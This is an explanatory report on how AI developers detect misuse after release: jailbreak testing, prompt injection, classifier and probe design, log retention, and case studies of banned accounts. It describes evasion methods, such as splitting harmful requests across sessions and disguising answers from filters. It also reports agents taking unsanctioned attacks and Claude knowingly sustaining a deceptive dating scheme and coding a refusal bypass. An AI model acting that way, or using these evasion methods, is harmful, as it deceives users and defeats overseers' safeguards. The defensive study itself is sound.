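# Post-deployment monitoring, open-source intelligence and information security as complementary defences for AI systems

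## What safety training does, and four ways harm gets past it

Safety training changes an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it refuses harmful requests and stays within its instructions. Developers also use three defences against harmful use that work outside the model. Post-deployment monitoring means observing how people use a released AI system, and how the system behaves, to detect and stop harm. Open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is unrelated to open-source software, means collecting and analysing publicly available information to answer a specific question, such as whether criminals are advertising access to a chatbot. Information security protects models, code, credentials and computers from theft, tampering and unauthorised use.

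### From request to refusal

Most people use AI models over the internet. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the user never has a copy. OpenAI offers its models through the ChatGPT app, a programming tool named Codex, and an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the models. To use the API, a customer needs an account and an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. A business that builds a tutoring service on the API may have thousands of users, and OpenAI may be unable to tell them apart because their requests can all use the same key.

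The model consists mainly of a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights. When a request arrives, the developer's computers use the weights and the text of the conversation so far to produce an answer piece by piece. The same weights serve many customers and do not change between conversations.

Safety training adjusts a model's weights before release. A model trained only on large amounts of text may complete a recipe for poison much as it completes a recipe for bread. The developer then trains it further, on example conversations that show the wanted behaviour and on ratings of its answers, until it is likely to refuse certain kinds of request. Most developers add adversarial training, in which they gather or generate inputs designed to defeat the refusals and train the model to refuse those too. But developers can only train against attacks they have examples of, and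 attackers keep finding new ones.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes an ordinary refusal. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, asked a chatbot how to make a lethal mixture at home. It answered, "I'm sorry I can't help with that", and most people who type such a question get no further.

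### What a request leaves out

A refusal of this kind is a response to text, and training cannot supply the information that the text leaves out. Training cannot establish who the user is. Someone may claim to be a nurse or a police officer, but the model receives that claim as text, without proof. The model also has no access to the user's other conversations, which may be in a different account or with a different company, or to what the user later does with the answer. The weights contain no information about who holds them, so they work the same way on a thief's computer as on the developer's.

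These gaps matter most for dual-use requests, meaning requests for knowledge or work that has both legitimate and harmful uses. A programmer who wants to repair a software flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it may send identical questions, in which case the model can't help the programmer without also helping the intruder.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports scores for this trade-off in biology. The scores cover the model's own responses, without the company's external filters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe requests and 0.970 for safe responses to dual-use ones, compared with 0.943 and 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology questions, where the score measures how well the model avoids needless refusals, Astra scored slightly lower than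 Sol, at 0.978 compared with 0.989. OpenAI ran these tests itself and judged safety against its own policy. The results indicate that training can separate permitted from forbidden content more accurately than before, but not that it can distinguish between two people who send the same words.

OpenAI has found a partial remedy that relies on information from outside the model. It trained Astra with a second, stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests the standard setting allows. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company applies the stricter setting to accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI also has a safeguard for self-harm and violence that gathers warning signs across conversations and passes them to the model.

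### Training and filters

When a request fails, the user often cannot tell whether the model refused it or a safety classifier stopped it. A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests, answers or whole conversations for signs of a given harm. Because classifiers observe use as it happens, they belong to monitoring, not safety training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates measures applied to the model from measures applied to the system around it.

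A developer can correct a filter without retraining the main model, and can aim it at a single kind of harm. But the filter runs on the developer's computers, so anyone who copies the model's weights can run the model without it. Trained refusals and filters can also fail separately. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals apart from its classifiers so that an input that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

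### Four routes

Harm can get past safety training by four routes.

1. Someone overcomes a refusal. The usual means is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse.

2. Each request looks legitimate and only the pattern is harmful. In its cyber threat model for Astra, OpenAI considers a user who spreads individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts, products and tools. The model has no reason to refuse any one of them, and honest users need the same answers.

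3. The wrong people gain access to the model or to a copy of it. They may take over a trusted customer's account, steal an API key or steal the weights. They may also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to use. Whoever holds the weights can alter them, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply.

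4. An agent acts beyond its authority with no malicious user. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. AISI had such a case in its own testing in 2026, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had pursued an unsanctioned attack in that incident.

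The routes can overlap, since a person with a stolen key may also need a jailbreak. Better safety training directly addresses jailbreaks and agents that overreach, but it does little against a harmful plan split into innocent-looking questions, and it cannot prevent theft.

### How safeguards withstand expert testing

Outside testers have published more evidence on jailbreaks than on any other route, and much of it comes from AISI. The institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. In its safeguard tests, expert staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

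Jailbreaking now takes more effort, at least in some cases. AISI compared how two leading systems, released six months apart, handled requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

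That comparison is limited to two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The improvement can't all be credited to safety training, because companies also added real-time filters and began fixing known jailbreaks faster over the same period. AISI measured whether the model complied, but a compliant answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

Safeguards are weaker outside biology. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), said that jailbreaking a model took 5 hours of work for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI also found that some models answered malicious requests without a jailbreak.

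AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard capability test accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, which would mean that the gaps between companies are largely a matter of choice.

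Testers have continued to find jailbreaks in newer models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its experts took six hours to find one for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing for the later GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI had reported, and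 AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts are deliberately hard, so the failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but it does matter for persistent attackers. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a live product also has filters. OpenAI applies the same logic in another test, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

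Repeated attempts matter for prompt injection too. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update (Bengio et al., 2025) used developers' own figures to put the success rate at about half when the attacker has ten tries, with a slow decline over time. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in simulated attacks, later tested Astra on 1,810 selected injections, and OpenAI published the results. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the earlier figure, but the improvement over Sol on the same attacks is substantial.

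*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches much the same judgement from a wider base. Human experts and attack algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of the most advanced systems, although developers have made this significantly harder. One competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in public use.

Refusals, then, mostly delay harm. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems are still worthwhile, because they give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The delay is temporary because the cost of building a model of any given ability has been falling quickly, and somebody will eventually release one with weaker safeguards.

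In biology and chemistry, OpenAI worries less about a single jailbreak getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Each further request would give the company another chance to refuse, block or ban. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and it seems more plausible for biology than for hacking, where an intruder may need only one piece of working attack code.

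## How monitoring after release works

OpenAI's hypothesis about biology holds only if its post-deployment monitoring detects the attacker's further requests. Companies also monitor their products for ordinary faults, but this requires different methods.

### Misuse and ordinary faults

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table below adds an invented example to each category.

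| Category | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A tutoring tool makes more mistakes after an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Answers slow down when a data centre fails |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | A chatbot flatters users instead of correcting them |
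| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A criminal uses a jailbreak to plan a break-in |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | A product lacks a notice that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | A small harm affects thousands of people |

Performance monitoring covers functionality, operations and much of human factors. Misuse monitoring falls mostly under security, although Rao and colleagues put breaches of a developer's terms of service under compliance.

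An engineer who wants to know how often a model makes mistakes can check a random sample. For a popular product, one conversation in a thousand would give a good estimate. The same sample would probably be useless to a team looking for misuse. If 100 conversations out of 10 million are malicious, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them. Misuse monitoring therefore has to screen nearly all traffic, which makes it expensive and raises privacy objections that performance monitoring can often avoid. Unlike software faults, people who misuse a model also change their behaviour to escape detection.

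The NIST report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that the centre ran in 2025 with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Participants said they lacked trusted standards. They often did not know what to measure, or what to do once a monitor had flagged something. Several of the other gaps they described affect misuse monitoring directly:

- Many organisations do little to track breaches of their terms of service. Participants gave the example of customers who adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material.
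- Companies share little information. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the business that offers it to the public monitors use and reports back. Companies also have few incentives to report incidents.
- Records of use do not reliably reveal what a user intended.
- Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and human reviewers may not keep up with the volume.

The report collects what practitioners and earlier authors said, but doesn't measure how many organisations fall short. Its workshops took place in April and May 2025, so the complaints predate the newest monitoring systems.

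Some of the information gap comes from how companies sell AI. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes which company holds which data. When the language-learning app Duolingo Max runs on an OpenAI model, Duolingo receives its users' data. OpenAI also processes the requests, but users and app makers often expect the host to respect their privacy. If someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no outside company receives the requests.

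### From a warning sign to a ban

Suppose an intruder opens several accounts with an AI company and asks for help with one small part of an attack at a time.

A safety classifier scores the first request, and may also score the answer while the model is producing it. This check can stop a harmful answer before the user has received all of it, whereas most later steps happen after the answer has been sent. But the classifier can use only the current exchange or conversation. A question about how a company's computers are connected is normal for a network engineer, so it gets a low score.

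The company then stores the request and answer in a log, along with data such as the classifier's score. If the same account asks for something plainly malicious a week later, staff can use the log to review earlier exchanges that looked harmless at the time.

Account-level analysis searches the log for patterns that no single exchange contains. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. One variation may look like a clumsy question, but an innocent user is unlikely to send hundreds. A sudden change in an account's behaviour can also mean that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

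The intruder in this example has divided the work among several accounts, so even the full history of any one account may look innocent. Cross-account analysis compares accounts, perhaps by their timing, wording or payment details, and can reveal the whole operation. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it needs this kind of analysis because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across many sessions and accounts.

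Software can flag a pattern of use without establishing whether it is malicious. For example, a company's security staff may test their own network, with permission, in ways that closely resemble an attack. A human investigator can read the flagged conversations, look into who the customer is and consider innocent explanations. Some investigations start with information from outside the AI developer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside Anthropic's own detection tools.

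Attribution means working out who is behind the activity. Anthropic attempts it where the evidence allows. An investigator may be sure that five accounts belong to one operation without knowing whether a criminal gang or a state agency runs it. The answer affects whom the company should warn and how likely the same people are to return.

The company can then ban the accounts. A ban stops further help, but the intruder keeps the answers already received and may open new accounts. An identity check makes it harder for the intruder to return. It also gives wrongly suspected customers a way to keep their access, though they give up some privacy. Anthropic also uses what its investigators learn to improve its classifiers.

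### How the classifiers work

Anthropic introduced its current type of filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Developers use it to generate many artificial conversations, then train the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, they can revise the description and generate new examples. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked requests and another checked answers as the model produced them. The system refused 0.38% of queries in real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use widely.

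*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to its original Constitutional Classifiers. The team had found two weaknesses when testing the older design. Attackers could break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a filter without access to the question could not interpret it.

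These tricks can make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor advice. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, the company then used a cheap check to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a more accurate, expensive one. Because a flag from the cheap check leads only to a closer look, developers can make that check very sensitive without refusing many more honest users.

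In the newest version, the cheap check is a linear probe. A model computes many intermediate values, or activations, as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into an estimated probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and the function σ converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

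A single token can produce a high score by chance, so the developers average the scores over 16 tokens during training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although many harmful exchanges start innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score innocent openings as suspicious. The developers therefore give most weight to the points where the probe's estimate of harm is highest.

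The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Anthropic built from its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Testers tried to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if one attack worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

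| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The newest design uses about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier, but the evidence that it is also more secure is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, but counts of one, two and five are too small to rank the three later designs. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Experts working outside Anthropic's reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using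 automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic reported these results, although AISI, the US centre and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system.

The paper contrasts the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. But the version of the older pair in this comparison refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate designs refused fewer than the newest one. The newest design's main gain is therefore that it uses less compute.

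The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless queries that the system wrongly refuses) cannot be much higher than 0.05%. Scientists may be wrongly refused more often than the average user, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

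OpenAI also uses two stages, but its fast first check looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filter determines whether content relates to biology, for example, and a more compute-intensive classifier runs only when it does. A topic filter should be harder to evade with a new kind of jailbreak, as long as the subject remains recognisable. But it sends a biology student's homework for the same closer inspection as an attacker's request.

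### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real.

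The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is:

share = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The base rate, π, is the proportion of all conversations that are malicious. The filter flags a proportion *r* of malicious conversations and a proportion *f* of harmless ones. With π at 0.00001, *r* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.001, about 0.9% of flagged conversations are malicious. When π is this small, *f* affects that share far more than *r* does. In ten million conversations, a filter that caught every malicious one would add five real alarms, while halving *f* would remove about 5,000 false ones.

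Now suppose a second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the filter | 95 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

The second check misses nine or ten malicious conversations that the filter had caught, but it leaves few enough alarms for people to realistically review. At ten minutes each, reviewing every alarm from the filter would take about 1,680 hours a day, or some 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Four people could review the alarms that remain after the second check.

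These figures are invented. A real second check would remove far fewer false alarms if both checks reacted to the same innocent words. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did with each other, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of check. Nobody knows the true base rate either. With only 10 malicious conversations a day, the same two checks would leave about 9 real alarms among 100 false ones.

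A mistaken ban can also do more harm than a mistaken refusal, because it can shut down a business that depends on the model, while a refusal leaves someone without an answer. So a company can reasonably let software refuse a request on its own but require a person to confirm a ban.

### Clio and the limits of aggregation

When a false alarm reaches a human reviewer, a stranger may read an innocent person's conversation. Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets analysts study how people use a model with less of this intrusion, by showing them aggregated patterns instead of individual conversations. An analyst might learn that many people use the model for help with tax forms without learning who they are.

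Rao and colleagues cite several limits that Clio's developers acknowledged. Clio's results cannot definitively establish what users intended, and patterns among Anthropic's users may not hold for other AI systems. The developers also noted that broad categories protect individuals' privacy but can hide a small group of criminals, while very narrow ones may describe a single identifiable person.

Companies can use aggregated data to study how people in general use a model, but to ban someone they need to know which account to close. Newer misuse-monitoring systems therefore examine individual customers' data and protect privacy by restricting who can read it.

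### The dispute over keeping logs

Zero data retention is a contract under which the provider does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want it because they handle confidential information. Anthropic's customers told the company that storing data with another supplier would require them to update contracts and notify their own clients. An extra copy of the data also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

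Individuals also have reasons for concern. Stein and colleagues note that people expect their use of AI to be private and may include personal details in their requests. OpenAI has called for legal protection of conversations with AI, comparable to existing forms of privilege, with exceptions for serious misuse. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify a user. In the base-rate example, the company scans 9,999,900 harmless conversations to find 100 malicious ones, which illustrates the objection to mass scanning.

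Developers reply that without logs they would miss some of the most serious misuse. Anthropic's examples include state espionage and data extortion, which it says become visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds people who disguise threats as routine research, and agents that continue after someone has told them to stop. The need for logs is hard to dispute, since software cannot compare today's request with one the company deleted yesterday, but this does not settle how long the company should keep them. Hundreds of variations of a prompt might show up within hours, while a patient attacker could spread requests over a longer period than a 30-day log covers.

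Anthropic and OpenAI both run automated checks on each exchange, even under zero data retention contracts, where they store nothing afterwards. These contracts therefore address concerns about stored copies, but they offer little to someone who objects to the scanning itself.

Anthropic now stores requests and answers by default for its strongest models. The November 2026 version of its *Covered Models* requires the company to keep them for at least 30 days, including when customers use the models through another company's cloud. The rule began in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It now also covers Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners can use.

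Automated systems review the stored data. A small group of approved staff can read it only in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic then deletes the data unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

Some business customers can temporarily use the Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstated this change, because the 30-day rule remains the default and the exception does not cover the Mythos models. The article usefully advises buyers to ask exactly what "zero retention" covers. Under Anthropic's ordinary zero-retention agreements, for instance, the company may temporarily store coded, non-text representations of requests to speed up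 its service.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, but OpenAI may, after written notice, replace that option for particular models and customers with one of two arrangements. Private Retention keeps the content in encrypted logs that staff may not review unless the law requires it. Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, allows staff to read content that its classifiers have flagged. In every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material.

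Both companies are also introducing systems that look for patterns across requests without giving their own staff access to the content. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The customer's data stays either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse the data, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

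Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, with gradual release starting in the autumn. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems send any warnings directly to them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must provide staff to handle the alerts. A large bank can do that, and would want to know if someone had stolen its credentials. This would work less well if the customer had too few staff to investigate, or was responsible for the misuse itself. An attacker using stolen accounts at several companies would also leave part of the trail in each company's storage, which could make the operation harder to recognise.

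Outsiders need a way to check these privacy promises. When OpenAI announced its system, nobody outside the company could confirm that it found patterns without staff reading the data, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical paper on the design, but a paper cannot show that the running system follows the design.

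Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two possible technical checks in a conference talk. Confidential computing processes data in protected hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere verify which software is running there. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation that led to a ban. To prove that the system made a mistake, a customer may have to hand over the material the system was meant to keep private.

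## What monitoring has caught and what it could not see

Much of the public evidence about what monitoring catches comes from Anthropic. Its threat intelligence team investigates misuse of its Claude models, bans the accounts responsible and publishes some of the cases. The conversations stay private, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company's description of them.

### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found some through automated safeguards and others through staff investigations. It banned more accounts during that period, but the study includes only those whose activity the team knew in enough detail to classify.

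The team summarised each user's actions and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques grouped under broader tactics, such as gaining access to a network or stealing data. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 matches, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Most of the activity was preparation. About two-thirds of the users (560) sought help developing malware, while only 54 used Claude to spread from one computer to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

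Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score, which draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, adds together ratings of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Someone who builds working malware therefore scores above zero even if investigators know of no victim. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a single zero would make the total zero. The disadvantage of Guru and colleagues' score is that it reflects how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

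About 33% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% did in the second six months. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, although part of this gap may arise because the scoring gives such techniques more weight.

The number of techniques a person used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because the attackers had set up Claude as an agent that carried out successive stages of the attack and chose many of the next steps itself. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it with dozens of medium-risk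 cases. Anthropic is developing signals for this kind of chained activity and has expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most common among high-scoring accounts.

### What a sample of caught accounts cannot show

The rise from 33% to 56% could mean that more attackers are using AI for dangerous work, or that Anthropic has become better at finding them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to a growing number of requests for help inside victims' networks. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* repeated the figures without the caveat about detection.

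Better detection could have a large effect. In the invented example below, the same mix of people misuses the model in both periods, and the company improves only at catching the serious misusers.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers using the model | 335 | 335 |
| Share of them in the sample | 10% | 25% |
| Other attackers using the model | 665 | 665 |
| Share of them in the sample | 10% | 10% |
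| Serious attackers as a share of the sample | 33.5% | 55.7% |

The sample shows almost exactly the rise that Anthropic reported, although the attackers have not changed. For changes in detection to explain the whole rise, detection of serious attackers would have to improve by a factor of about two and a half relative to detection of the rest. The published data don't show whether it did.

Selecting well-documented accounts may also distort the picture, because it probably favours people who used Claude heavily or whom staff investigated closely. A careful attacker who divided the work among several AI companies might leave too little evidence at any one of them to classify. Bans affect the results too, because someone Anthropic catches writing malware can't go on to use Claude inside a victim's network. The small number of lateral-movement cases therefore doesn't show that attackers rarely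 want this help. The study also concludes that the total number of attackers is growing, but a selected subset can't establish that.

The same selection bias affects company threat reports generally. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A report like this can show that a kind of misuse happens, and sometimes how investigators noticed it, but it contains no information about the operations they missed.

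A company could estimate how many malicious accounts it has missed by comparing two separate ways of finding them. Suppose its classifiers identify 200 malicious accounts, outside tips identify 50, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers have found 40% of the accounts in the tips. If they find the same share of all malicious accounts, the true total is about 500, and the company has missed 270 of them. Careful users are likely to escape both methods, so this estimate would probably be too low.

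### A fraud that no single conversation revealed

Anthropic's September report describes a dating-app business that shows what can go wrong when a safeguard examines only one conversation. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for their invented members, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Users got a limited number of messages and paid for more.

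The studio also hired real people and mixed them into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. They made the live video calls and social media connections that Claude could not, which helped persuade users that the AI personas were real too.

Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic concluded that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible from inside any exchange. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. In a few sampled cases, Claude also identified the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the part, including in conversations where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. But a legitimate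 role-play app might give similar instructions to entertain customers who know they are talking to software. Telling the two apart required knowing what the apps had told their customers, which the conversations did not show.

The fraud became clear only when investigators could connect the personas with the apps and the business behind them. Anthropic does not report which signal came first. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks, which pass many hidden users' requests to a model through accounts held under other names. Anthropic often closes such accounts through its general checks for account abuse, so the first signal may have been unrelated to dating.

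Even then, Anthropic could see only part of the business. The studio used another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third model to create profile pictures. It had also designed the apps to hide some features during app-store review. Anthropic passed information to the other AI companies, Apple and Google. Its report does not include how much money users lost.

### Split requests and products that outlast a ban

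Other cases in the report involve the same weakness. Claude refused nine of an Iranian user's ten direct requests for malicious software, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks across smaller sessions. A buyer in Russia used Claude to find suppliers and draft enquiries for goods with military uses. Anthropic notes that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane.

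Monitoring can also work too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group still test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude.

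In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic stopped the development work by banning the account. The platform runs on local computers with local AI models, so the ban did not affect its use.

### Five biological cases

The September report also describes five cases of biological research. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. It withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

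The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so the immediate risk was small. Investigators continued because the application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

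Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The scientists' requests went through a service with zero data retention, which hid their content. But the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts without zero data retention, and Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it knows from those accounts. The developers referred to the scientists as customers who disliked being blocked.

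Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developers were using new consumer subscriptions under different identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention contracts. When Claude would refuse a biology request, the platform now sent it to a more permissive model. Claude had written much of the code for this routing because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also advanced, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

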